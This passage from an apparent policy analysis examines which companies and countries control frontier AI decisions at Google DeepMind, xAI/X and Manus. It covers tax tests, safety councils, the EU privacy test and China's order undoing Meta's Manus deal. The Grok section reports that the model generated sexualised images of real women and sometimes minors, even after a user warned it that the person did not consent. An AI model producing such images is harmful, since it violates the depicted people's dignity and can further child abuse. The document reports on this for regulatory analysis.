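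DeepMind's accounts lawfully omit some of the most useful facts. British accounting rules allow a wholly owned subsidiary to leave out its dealings with sister companies, and DeepMind used that exemption. It also left out any breakdown of its turnover. A reader therefore cannot tell from the accounts which company buys the research, in which country, or who owns the resulting models. CompTrack's *DeepMind Technologies Limited* gives 30 September 2026 as the due date for the 2025 accounts, which an official should check for changes.

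### What the research contracts imply

DeepMind's accounts fit a contract research arrangement, in which one company does the work and another pays for it and owns the results. DeepMind calls its income "contract research and development service revenue" and includes a margin in its fees. It books the income as the work proceeds because, it says, the customer benefits immediately. Google LLC, an American company between DeepMind and Alphabet in the chain of ownership, has promised in writing to support DeepMind financially for at least a year. The customers and Google LLC therefore appear to carry most of the risk that the research fails.

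Turnover exceeded administrative expenses by 9.8% in 2023 and by 18.9% in 2024. A fixed mark-up on all costs would have produced the same percentage in both years. The group may have changed the mark-up, or it may have repaid some of the 2023 costs without adding a profit, which would have lowered that year's percentage.

Under the OECD test, this arrangement is valid only if the customer's own staff control the research. If people in London made the main choices, the London side should receive more than a service fee. But the extra income might not be due to DeepMind Technologies, because it doesn't employ those people. An inspector could argue that the company is their employer in substance because it bears the cost of their salaries. That argument would be stronger if the company's two directors told the researchers what to do, but nothing in the accounts suggests that they do.

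An authority may already have looked into this. DeepMind's accounts mention continuing reviews of past tax years but give no details, because disclosure could seriously prejudice the company's position. The auditor, Ernst & Young, read the company's board minutes and transfer pricing policy, so a regulator with the power to demand documents can ask for both by name.

### The lab's leaders

Until the summer of 2026, it was reasonable to argue that London directed much of the work. Hassabis kept running the lab from there after the sale to Google, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026), and in 2023 he became chief executive of the merged unit. But in June 2025 Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, also became Google's chief AI architect, according to The Star's *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*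 (2025). In this new post he reported directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in California, without going through Hassabis.

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, with few people reporting to him. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president under Pichai, and Google appointed no new chief executive for the unit. According to Pichai's memo, quoted by 9to5Google (2026), Kavukcuoglu is in charge of "Gemini model development", frontier research and the Gemini app. Employees told Fortune (2026) that the change moved power back to Google's headquarters in Mountain View.

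Their view deserves some caution, because staff in the middle of a reshuffle may exaggerate its effects and a reporting line does not determine where people work. Still, the new arrangement removes the only executive outside California who could plausibly have claimed the final say over Gemini. Neither man was on the board of DeepMind Technologies, so nothing had to change at that company, and an official relying on the company register would not have seen the reshuffle.

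Public announcements are weaker evidence of who controls development, because companies choose their best-known names for them. Kavukcuoglu signed Google's blog post introducing Gemini 2.5 in March 2025, and Pichai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu jointly signed the one for Gemini 3 that November. The posts still show that Google presents the models as its own and not as the product of a London subsidiary.

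### Who can refuse a launch

Google has published more about its approval bodies than about its contracts. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, when tests showed a model nearing a dangerous level of capability, such as giving serious help to someone building a weapon, staff would write a response plan for a governance body to approve. The framework gave Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council as examples of such bodies. A model that had reached the dangerous level could be generally released only after the appropriate body judged its safety case, a written argument that the risk was acceptable, to be adequate, which in effect gave that body the power to refuse release.

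Two of these councils belonged to Google DeepMind and the third to Google, and the words "such as" meant the group could choose another. None of them was a company. The passage did not name a legal entity for any council or the country where it met, whereas OpenAI's framework names the responsible companies.

There is some evidence of a role for London. In April 2025 Google DeepMind named Shane Legg, who had founded DeepMind with Hassabis, as leader of the AGI Safety Council. Two Google DeepMind executives chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Google's arrangements have since changed, and its Launch Review forum now approves releases. A regulator would want to know whether the council of Google managers and Alphabet directors can overrule the forum, and whether Pichai can overrule both.

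The EU's Code of Practice, which Google has signed, may help to establish this. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for checking that their risk management works, and that the results must go to the board "or an equivalent governance body". For Google that could be the board of Google LLC, the board of Alphabet or perhaps the council. The choice would show where the group itself thinks oversight belongs. Gomez and colleagues also found little evidence that outside checks reach beyond tests of particular models to matters such as who may override a safety decision. So even a well-tested Gemini model may come with no independent confirmation that the forum could have stopped it.

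### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and let people use it for free within a week. Its model card, the developer's report on a model's limits and safety tests, did not appear until mid-April and was six pages long. A fuller version followed at the end of the month.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and calling the release a dangerous precedent. Google and 15 other companies had made these commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment, to be open about how they did so, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played.

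Google responded that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Earlier in the year, it had said the model card was missing because the model was experimental.

Google had a fair defence based on the text of the commitments, which set no deadline for a model card. But calling the model "experimental" was a poor excuse once anyone with an account could use it. The assurance about outside testing also did not answer the complaint, which was about what the public could read when the model came out.

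Google appears in the list of signatories simply as "Google", which might mean Google LLC or the whole group, while the letter complained about a business unit. The ambiguity had little practical effect because the commitments were voluntary and Britain had no law requiring developers to publish safety tests of new models. The AI Security Institute tested models by agreement and had no power to demand a test.

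Suppose Parliament had given the institute that power, and it had demanded the test results from DeepMind Technologies, the obvious British company to ask. DeepMind Technologies could have replied truthfully that it employed no testers. Its directors could have asked Google for the results but had no authority to insist. A law written for this group would let the institute send demands directly to Google LLC, and would make a British subsidiary responsible for producing documents that its parent can supply. Officials would also need the power to question people in Britain, whoever employs them. Britain's strongest leverage over Google DeepMind probably comes from the researchers who work in London, more than from the company that sells their research.

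### Findings on the three decisions

Google's management in California most likely now makes the final decisions on training, though this is unproved. Kavukcuoglu oversees the development of Gemini and answers to Pichai, while the London company depends on Google LLC for support and owns no significant machines. The London board almost certainly does not decide on training runs. Naming the company that gives final approval is little better than a guess. Google LLC is the best candidate, but Pichai also runs Alphabet, and Kavukcuoglu's post as chief AI architect is, according to Reuters, an Alphabet one. The budget approval for Gemini 4 would settle the point if it showed who signed and on behalf of which company.

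According to Google, a forum at Google DeepMind makes the safety sign-off decision, and there is no strong reason to doubt that the forum meets and approves launches. Confidence is low about which country the decision is made in and which company employs the people who make it. London may have a larger share in this decision than in the others, given who led the earlier councils. To find out, an official would need the forum's membership list, with each member's employer and place of work, and the minutes of a meeting where it delayed a launch. The flagship version of Google's newest Gemini model missed a planned launch in June 2026, but a missed date is not enough evidence, because engineering trouble would look the same from outside as a safety refusal.

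The weights probably do not belong to DeepMind Technologies (moderate confidence), because a contract researcher normally hands over its results. Its balance sheet lists no models, but that is weak evidence, because companies usually record research as an expense even when they own the results. There is no good public evidence of which company does own the weights. The research services agreement should name the owner, but to find out who can copy the files, an official would need the access list, again with employers and locations.

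### OpenAI's committee at the nonprofit

OpenAI has put a safety veto outside the company that sells its models. When it set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee can halt releases and now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, so an official who wants a release stopped has a named legal entity to write to. Google's published framework did not identify one. However, the Foundation also benefits when the models sell, because its stake in the for-profit company gains value.

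A formal power may also fail when someone uses it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees had threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft was ready to hire them all. Altman returned within five days, with a new board. Delaying a model is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and the two requests for delay that Kolter described in court are better evidence of control than the committee's charter.

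Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. In a young company with one important board, the committee's place is obvious. If a legislature extended the rule to groups like Alphabet without specifying which company in the group it covers, DeepMind Technologies could comply by making its two directors the committee. They would have no staff to consult and no launch decisions to make. To be effective, the rule would have to apply to the company whose executives approve the release.

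## Grok: one model, several regulators, different companies

Public documents do not make clear which company makes the decisions at Google DeepMind. Grok has drawn far more official attention, but the authorities have not agreed on which company to pursue. Grok is the name of both a chatbot built into X, formerly Twitter, and the family of models behind it. Elon Musk's company xAI makes both. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and sometimes of minors, many of which appeared on X. One group of researchers estimated that there were about 3 million such pictures, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026).

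### The companies behind Grok

X's company in the EU is X Internet Unlimited Company, or XIUC, in Dublin. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes the ownership chain above it. Two holding companies separate XIUC from the US company X Corp., which belongs to X Holdings Corp. On 28 March 2025 X Corp. and the developer of Grok, then called X.AI Corp., became sister companies under a new parent, X.AI Holdings Corp. Britain's privacy regulator now addresses the developer as X.AI LLC. XIUC and the developer therefore share an owner, but neither owns the other, so XIUC cannot direct the developer as a shareholder.

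Musk wrote on X that this merger would "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent" of the two businesses. But a month later the group told the Commission that X Corp. would continue to operate independently of X.AI Corp., and that XIUC would have exclusive authority over decisions about providing X in the EU.

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, and X with it. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SpaceX sold shares to the public that June. Musk was the majority shareholder of X Holdings before these deals, though the percentage is redacted in the Commission's text, and XIUC had told the Commission that it believed he controlled SpaceX as well. Most of xAI's co-founders left within two months of the sale, and Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt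 from the foundations up". A regulator's record of the group from January would therefore have named the wrong ultimate parent by February and many people who had left by April.

### Whom each authority named

| Authority | Subject | Whom it named |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland's privacy regulator | Sexualised images made with Grok on X | XIUC |
| Britain's privacy regulator | Sexualised images, and how Grok was developed | XIUC and X.AI LLC |
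| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Spread of the images on X | X, but not xAI |
| European Commission, in its 2025 decision | Blue ticks, advertising records and researchers' access to data on X | XIUC, X Holdings, X.AI Holdings and Musk |
| Ireland's media regulator | How X handles users' complaints | XIUC, X Holdings and Musk |

The Data Protection Commission (2026), Ireland's privacy regulator, opened its inquiry into XIUC in February. It is XIUC's lead authority under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which places most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The inquiry covers Grok only as part of X. It will examine whether XIUC had a lawful basis for using people's data, assessed the risks and designed the product to protect them. The regulator did not explain why it left out the developer. The most likely reason is that it is the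 lead authority for XIUC, but XIUC may know little about the design of a model that another company built.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026) named both companies in its investigation. Britain is outside the EU's system of lead authorities, so the ICO did not have to decide which European office was in charge. The investigation covers the development and use of Grok, including technical design choices and safeguards. The ICO has not yet reached a view on whether either company broke the law. Naming both companies is the better way to learn who controls the model, because officials can ask each the same question and compare the answers.

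Ofcom's choice followed from the wording of Britain's Online Safety Act. The Act covers services where users share material with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. X is plainly in the first group, but a chatbot on its own may fall outside all three. *X marks the spot*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, concludes that Ofcom could investigate the platform that spread the images but could not directly investigate the company that built the tool, except perhaps over age checks for pornography. In February the British government promised to close this gap by placing duties about illegal content on all chatbot providers.

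None of these three authorities had to find out who controlled Grok's safeguards before choosing whom to investigate. The best public clue is that xAI announced in January, after the outcry, that it had added measures to block sexualised images of real people. The measures did not fully work, since Reuters found in February that Grok would still make such images even after a user had warned it that the person did not consent. But they suggest that the developer, which two of the three authorities had left out, had the power to change the model's behaviour. Tax inspectors value records of who acted in a crisis as similar evidence of control.

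French prosecutors summoned Musk himself to answer questions in April 2026 about allegations that included complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material, but he did not appear.

### The European Commission's case against Musk

The Commission's decision of December 2025 contains the fullest official account of who controls the companies around Grok, although it was not about Grok itself. The Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision in January 2026. The Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, through its sale of blue "verified" ticks, its poor archive of advertisements and its restrictions on researchers. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, observes that the Commission used the tools of competition law to hold the people and companies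 with influence over a platform responsible for it.

The Digital Services Act places duties on the "provider" of a service but does not define the word. The Commission gave it its everyday meaning of whoever provides the service, whatever their legal form. It also argued that a subsidiary may run a website without being able to set the service's legal and technical conditions. If the subsidiary only carries out its parent's strategy, compliance depends on the parent's decisions, so the law has to reach the parent. On this reading, a provider can be one economic unit made up of several companies and even a controlling shareholder.

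For the companies, the Commission relied on competition law's presumption that a parent that owns all of a company's shares exercises decisive influence over it. It needed more evidence for Musk, so it cited X Holdings' articles of association, a securities filing and an American court order that described Musk as chairman, sole director and controlling shareholder after the purchase of Twitter. It also cited a November 2022 post in which Musk announced the changes to the blue ticks, and one from February 2023 suggesting personal involvement in ending free access to Twitter's data, which researchers had used.

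The posts are good evidence on the ticks and on researchers, because in them the owner announced the changes that led to the breaches. They are weaker evidence on the advertising archive, because none of them is about it. They also date from before August 2023, when the Act began to apply to X, and the Commission's list of evidence on control included no minutes of XIUC's board. The group assured the Commission that XIUC would decide alone, but the Commission was not persuaded that this changed who had influence.

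X objected that the Commission had addressed the decision that brought X under the Act's strictest rules only to the Dublin company. X argued that a decision binds only its addressees, so the parent companies could not have broken duties under it. The Commission answered that it had designated a service, not a company, and that before doing so it had no power to demand information about the group's structure. X also argued that lawmakers had deliberately chosen "provider" over competition law's "undertaking". In the Commission's view, "undertaking" belongs to a different field of law.

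X won one point, at least in practice. In July 2024 the Commission had treated everything Musk controlled as the provider, including SpaceX, the brain-implant company Neuralink and a tunnelling firm. X replied that these companies worked in unrelated markets and that the Commission had sent them no questions about their shareholders, and the final decision left the companies out. Less than two months later SpaceX bought xAI and X, so a new case using the same reasoning could include SpaceX again, this time as their parent company.

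X.AI Holdings has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision (EUR-Lex, *Action brought on 16 February 2026*, 2026). It argues that treating several companies as one is an exception to the principle that each person answers for its own conduct, and that nothing in the Digital Services Act authorises that exception. It also complains that the Commission fined it for a period before it existed. This complaint is serious because the Commission traced the breaches back to 2023, and X.AI Holdings became the parent only in March 2025.

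Even if the Commission wins, its reasoning may not carry over to AI models. The AI Act does define "provider", so the Commission could not rely on the word's everyday meaning. The Commission also supported its reading of the Digital Services Act with that law's definition of turnover, which refers to an undertaking, but the AI Act's article on fines for model providers does not.

### Ireland's media regulator in the High Court

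Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, enforces other parts of the Digital Services Act. In the autumn of 2025 it began investigating whether X let users appeal when X rejected their reports about posts. Irish Legal News' *High Court* recounts that the regulator addressed its notice of the investigation to the "provider of X in the European Union" and sent it to XIUC, X Holdings and Musk. Lawyers for Musk and X Holdings replied that XIUC was the only provider. They also argued that the regulator could not open an investigation into two parties and decide only later whether the law applied to them.

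Musk and X Holdings then took the regulator to the High Court, saying that they were based in the United States and did not provide X in the EU, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk and X granted High Court permission* (2025). On 8 December 2025 the court allowed the case to go ahead and, according to Echo Live's *Elon Musk and X granted High Court permission*, halted the investigation until the hearing. By June 2026 the regulator was telling the court that it believed Musk had "decisive influence" over X, in the words of The Irish Times' headline, *Irish media regulator believes Elon Musk has ‘decisive influence’ over X* (2026). Brennan (2026), in *Elon Musk's X brings another five judicial review actions*, reported five other new cases by X in July, and in October X lost a challenge to how the regulator handles users' complaints.

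In November Mr Justice Barry O'Donnell ruled against Musk and X Holdings and let the investigation resume. They can raise the same points again if the investigation goes against them, so the ruling did not finally decide that Musk is a provider. The judge meant the ruling to guide the remaining cases and allow shorter judgments in them, according to The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk's 'lead' challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026).

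On 7 December the court rejected another challenge, by a company in the X group. O'Loughlin (2026) reports in *Elon Musk fails in second challenge against Irish media watchdog* that lawyers this time successfully argued that "provider" could cover more than one legal entity and that X could not "atomise" the term. The ruling helps the European Commission's argument, although an Irish judge's reading does not bind the EU's courts.

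Other regulators may find the order of events more useful than the definition. The Irish media regulator sent its notice to everyone who might be responsible and left the investigation to determine who was. The court accepted this approach, but only after the investigation had stalled for about eleven months. An AI regulator that needed to stop a training run could not wait that long. A statute could avoid the delay by allowing officials to question any company in a group from the start, without having to treat it as a suspect.

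### The EU's privacy test for locating a decision-maker

Data protection law has the closest existing parallel to the tax tests. Under the "one-stop shop", a company with offices in several EU countries normally deals with one lead authority. This is the authority in the country of the company's "main establishment", meaning its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides why and how personal data is used and has the power to have those decisions implemented.

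Until 2024 it was unclear whether a European headquarters automatically counted as a company's main establishment. The French authority asked the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities sit together. The Board's *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024) limits that status to a headquarters that takes the decisions itself and can have them carried out. If those powers lie outside the EU, the company has no main establishment for that use of data. The one-stop shop then no longer applies, and each national authority can act on its own.

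An authority applying the opinion first identifies the controller for a particular use of data. It then finds the controller's EU offices, whether branches or subsidiaries, and asks which of them makes the decisions about that use. The answer can differ from one use to the next. Suppose an American developer sells subscriptions from Dublin and has a laboratory in Paris that chooses which European posts go into training and can order engineers to remove them. Dublin may be the main establishment for billing data and Paris for training data. If managers in California choose the posts instead, the company has no main establishment for training data, regardless of how many people work in Dublin.

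The company has to prove its claim. It can point to its privacy policy or its records of how it uses data, but it wrote those itself, so the authorities may ask for more evidence or disagree. The authorities share their conclusion with each other and can take a dispute to the Board. The Board has warned that a company may not choose the authority it prefers.

The test exists partly so that the lead authority is close to the office that can answer its questions and can send orders straight to people who can carry them out. The European Commission's first draft of the GDPR would have allowed a main establishment even if nobody in the EU made the decisions. Lawmakers removed that part, and the Board took this as a sign that they wanted real decision-making in the EU.

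The OECD's tax test and the privacy test both look for the people who actually decide. The privacy test has some advantages for a safety regulator. It puts the burden of proof on the company, which holds the evidence, and it allows the answer "none", which the two-way comparison in the Apple case did not. But it looks for decision-makers only inside the EU, so it can establish that nobody in Dublin decides without identifying who in California does.

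### The French fine on Google

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had used the same idea five years before the opinion, when it fined Google LLC, the American company, €50 million on 21 January 2019. The CNIL found that people setting up an Android phone did not get clear information about how Google used their data, and had not validly agreed to personalised advertising.

Google argued that the CNIL lacked jurisdiction because Google Ireland was its European headquarters and the Irish regulator should therefore lead. The CNIL accepted that Google Ireland was a substantial company, with thousands of employees and advertising sales across Europe, but found that it did not decide how Google used the data in question. Google's privacy policy did not present the Irish company as the decision-maker. Google had also told the Irish regulator in December 2018 that it would finish transferring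 responsibility for European users' data to Google Ireland by the end of January, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that Google Ireland was already in charge. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020.

Google's new terms took effect the day after the fine. They made Google Ireland responsible for European users' data, and the Irish regulator became the lead for new cases. Changing terms takes much less effort than moving the managers who make decisions, but under the 2024 opinion an authority can still ask whether anyone in Dublin makes the decisions that the documents assign to them.

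### Applying the test to Grok's training

No regulator has published a full application of the test to Grok's training, so this is analysis rather than a regulator's finding. Developing Grok involves at least two uses of personal data. X collects posts and messages from people in Europe and makes them available for AI development, and the developer trains a model on them.

XIUC, X's European company in Dublin, has a reasonable claim to be in charge of the collection. The group says XIUC has sole authority over how X operates in the EU. If XIUC's managers decide whether European posts may leave X for training, and engineers obey when the managers refuse, XIUC passes the test for that step.

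Somebody at xAI presumably decides which data to use for each training run, how to filter it and when to start, and nothing public suggests that this person works in Dublin. The group's statement about XIUC's authority covered the social network and did not mention models. If X.AI LLC is the controller for training and no EU office makes those decisions for it, it has no main establishment for this purpose. The French, Italian or any other national authority could then open its own case against the American company.

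The EU's two approaches to X are in some tension. The Irish privacy regulator acts as lead authority for XIUC, which makes most sense if people in Dublin make real decisions. The European Commission found that Musk exercises decisive influence over the same company. Both can be right, because an owner may set a platform's strategy and leave routine choices about data to a subsidiary. But a decision to train the group's flagship model on Europeans' posts does not look routine. Other privacy authorities could fairly cite the Commission's evidence and ask XIUC to prove that its people in Dublin make real decisions.

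XIUC has consistently told the Commission and the courts that it runs X in Europe. This position helps the group in both settings, because it keeps fines away from the parent companies and privacy cases with one regulator.

### The pause in training on Grok Bot data

In November 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked X to stop training AI models on information gathered by Grok Bot, an AI agent that carries out tasks for users. Some of the information was about people other than those users. X confirmed that it had suspended this use, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a report by POLITICO. On 4 December the DPC announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several unnamed companies had dropped plans to train on private messages obtained through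 such tools.

X had given way before. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to the High Court over the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to suspend that use. The regulator could bring the case in Dublin because there was an Irish company to sue.

The pause shows that a request from Dublin can change what goes into an American model, which most regulators have not achieved. It does not show that XIUC has the power the privacy test requires. X may have stopped because managers in Dublin switched off the supply of data and the developer had to accept it. Or XIUC may have forwarded the request to the United States, where somebody at xAI or SpaceX decided it was not worth disputing. Either way, the result would look the same from outside, and the public confirmation came from "X", which could mean any of several companies.

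To tell the two apart, the regulator could ask for the instruction that stopped the data flow, including who wrote it, who employed them and when it was given. Technical logs would show whether someone in Dublin could stop the flow without the developer's help. The strongest evidence would be a case in which XIUC refused a transfer that xAI wanted and the refusal held, because a subsidiary that has only passed on decisions its parent was willing to make has not shown any power of its own.

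The regulator also has to verify the pause. It says it will work to ensure that the companies keep their commitments, but the developer probably holds the training records, and the regulator's inquiry into XIUC does not cover the developer. A promise to stop using new data also does not remove anything that existing models learned from the data before November.

Even a well-documented power to withhold data would be limited, because xAI could still train the next Grok on everything else if XIUC cut off every European post. Privacy law gives the Irish regulator some control over one source of training data, but a regulator worried about a dangerous training run would need authority over the people who can stop it.

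## Manus: a Singapore company that China treated as its own

Manus makes an AI agent that plans and carries out tasks such as market research or writing software with little supervision. It is not known as a developer of frontier models. Its case matters because China intervened even though the company is incorporated in Singapore. In April 2026 China ordered the American group Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, apparently because Manus had started in China. The Irish and British authorities investigating Grok, by contrast, each had a company in Dublin they could write to about X.

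### From Beijing to Singapore

According to a Chinese disputes lawyer writing for the legal publisher Chambers, Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, started his first software company in Wuhan around 2015. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology followed in April 2022, and its engineers reportedly built the early version of Manus. The Singaporean company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., dates from about 2023. The Manus agent came out in March 2025. That spring, the American venture fund Benchmark led a $75 million investment, and one of its partners joined the board.

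In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and closed its operations in China. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed a price, but press estimates run from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop serving customers in China.

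On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules, including those on technology exports, data transfers and investment abroad. Beijing also reportedly restricted two co-founders from leaving the country, according to *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026), a notice from NTU, a Singapore university. But Chambers notes that the original newspaper report described advice not to travel rather than a formal exit ban, and that the ministry said on 2 April that it knew nothing about the matter.

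### An order without reasons

On 27 April, an office of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, issued a one-sentence order. It prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and required the parties to revoke the deal, in the English wording of Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The order did not name Meta or explain the decision.

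The order came from the office that administers China's rules on security review of foreign investment, so lawyers infer that those rules are its legal basis. The law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) describes the order as the first under these rules to undo a completed deal. According to the translation in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*, the rules cover investment that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" within China's territory. Foreign investors must report a deal in advance if it would give them "actual control" of a business in a sensitive field such as key technologies. Holding more than half the shares counts as control, as does any other means of significantly influencing the business's decisions, staff, finances or technology. If the investment has already happened, the office can order the parties to restore the situation that existed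 before it.

The word "territory" is a difficulty because Meta bought a company in Singapore. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*, by a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, suggests two possible answers. One is that the original Chinese company may still have had some presence in China, so Meta had indirectly invested there. Xiao still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025, which gives this theory some support. But Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), an alert by another law firm, states that the original Chinese company had been dissolved, which would have left little in China for Meta to invest in.

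Trivium also suggests that the technology should never have left China without approval, so China never lost its authority over it. Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer writing for the International Bar Association, takes this seriously in *The Meta-Manus deal* because engineers had developed much of the agent's design in China. But according to Morgan Lewis, China's list of controlled technologies has no entry for AI agents or large language models. Chambers adds that the entry closest to Manus's work restricts certain language technologies only if they are specifically designed for Chinese or China's minority languages. O'Melveny notes that export rules would not have let officials cancel the purchase.

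Chambers offers a third reading, based on the word "project". On this reading, the office treated the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous matter, so Meta had indirectly invested in a project that began in China. This reading fits the wording best but is the hardest to limit. Chambers concedes that nobody can say in advance how strong a connection with China is enough, and presents the argument as a reconstruction because the office never specified what the project included.

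Meta said the transaction "complied fully with applicable law", according to Michigan Public's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). That position is reasonable if Manus had closed everything in China, but no Chinese court will test it because the law makes security review decisions final.

### Why the order worked

In April Trivium doubted that China could enforce the order, since neither company was in China, but both complied. Morgan Lewis explains that China's leverage depends on what the parties still have there, which may include the buyer's sales and suppliers, the founders' families, or remaining staff and data. The firm does not say which of these mattered to Meta. If officials did advise two founders not to travel, that may have mattered more than any theory of territorial jurisdiction.

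The order came less than four months after the ministry announced its assessment, while the European Commission took three years to reach its decision on Apple. China was faster partly because it published no reasons and allowed no appeal. Chambers contrasts this with the American law that forced the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or leave the market. Congress published its reasons for that law, and the Supreme Court reviewed and upheld it. A safety regulator subject to court review could use China's test but would probably take longer to apply it.

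### Origin is not control

The tax tests described earlier identify the people who make decisions and the company that employs them. Morgan Lewis says the Chinese authorities looked instead at where engineers had developed the technology, where the team had gained its expertise and how the intellectual property had left the original company. An inspector applying the OECD's control test in early 2026 would probably have found that Meta's executives in California and Manus's managers in Singapore were making the important decisions. If the travel reports are right, some of those managers were in China that spring, but only because officials had asked them to stay.

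No authority has applied an origin test to a frontier model, so we can only reason by analogy about how one would apply. Britain could claim Google DeepMind because the lab began in London, and the United States could claim it because Google Brain, which merged into it, was American. Neither claim would help an official find the person who could stop a training run.

One advantage of using origin as the test is that a company cannot change it. In the hypothetical $2 billion training run, one researcher's move from London to San Francisco shifted control over releases from Britain to the United States. An origin test would have given the same result before and after the move.

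Regulating the project could also close the gap in California's law for a company that holds the weights but has trained nothing. A law that attached duties to the model could transfer them from the original developer to whichever company received the weights, even if the group had since dissolved the subsidiary that did the training.

### The tax charge for leaving

Tax law also deals with companies that build something valuable in one country and then move it to another. Many countries tax the move as though the company had sold what it is taking. An EU directive has required member states to do this since 2020 when a company moves assets or its tax residence abroad. The authority taxes the difference between the market value of what leaves and its value in the tax accounts. Germany can value a whole function, such as a research department with its know-how and prospects, as one package.

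The OECD guidelines reach a similar result through transfer prices. If a subsidiary gives a sister company something that an independent firm would have charged for, the sister company must pay the arm's-length price. In 2010, Facebook's Irish subsidiary had to pay its parent for existing technology for much the same reason.

Manus's reported figures show how such a charge differs from what China did. The press valued the company at about $500 million in the spring of 2025. If all of that value had been in China and the tax accounts had recorded $20 million of it, a 25% exit tax on the EU model would have applied to the other $480 million and come to $120 million. Meta paid about $2 billion half a year later, but China would have had no exit claim on the extra $1.5 billion.

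An exit charge therefore settles the first country's claim once the company has paid for the value it built up before leaving. China asserted power over a sale that happened months after the move, and it demanded that the sale be reversed instead of asking for money. The OECD accepts that an experienced team can be part of what a group transfers, but it does not generally expect payment each time an individual employee changes company. China seems to have treated the team's background as part of what made Manus Chinese.

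China also has a tax rule that is closer to its treatment of Manus. Under this rule, China can tax a foreign seller on the sale of a foreign company if the sale in effect transfers Chinese assets and has no reasonable business purpose. Chambers lists the rule among those that only media reports have connected with the case.

The timing of an exit charge would be useful to a safety regulator, because the tax authority has to learn of the move when it happens. A safety law could require a developer to notify officials before it moved its weights, its release panel or a large research team abroad. Officials could then ask questions while the staff were still in the country. The payment would not help, since a developer that had paid to leave could still train whatever it liked abroad.

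### What Meta had to give back

Returning the shares would not have ended Meta's involvement in Manus. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Meta barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems from the start of June. Meta also stopped its own employees from using Manus's tools for internal projects. They were told in a memo to move existing work onto Meta's systems and start nothing new on Manus.

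Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026), published on 11 August, that it would delete data that certain users had created since 29 December 2025, the day Meta acquired the company. The deletion took place on 23 and 24 August. Users could save a copy beforehand and restore it from 25 August, so Manus may have recovered much of the data. Manus attributed the deletion to its separation from Meta and to regulatory requirements "in specific jurisdictions", which it did not identify.

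On 1 September Manus announced that it was operating independently under its founding team, which Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026) also reported. Manus did not say who owned it. In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) had reported that early investors, including the Chinese group Tencent, were taking part in a $2 billion buyback, and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, where its engineers began.

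These steps show how Meta controlled Manus in practice. Meta owned the company, shared systems with it, used its tools and had become responsible for new customer data. A regulator examining a frontier developer could check the same things by asking which staff can log into which systems, and which company can cut off their access. In Manus's case, cutting off access took until 1 September, more than four months after the order.

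Meta cannot return some of what it gained. Its engineers had five months to learn how Manus's agent worked before the systems were separated, and it is unclear whether Meta kept any of the code. The problem would be worse with a frontier model, because a former owner could keep a hidden copy of the weights.

### Moving to escape the rules

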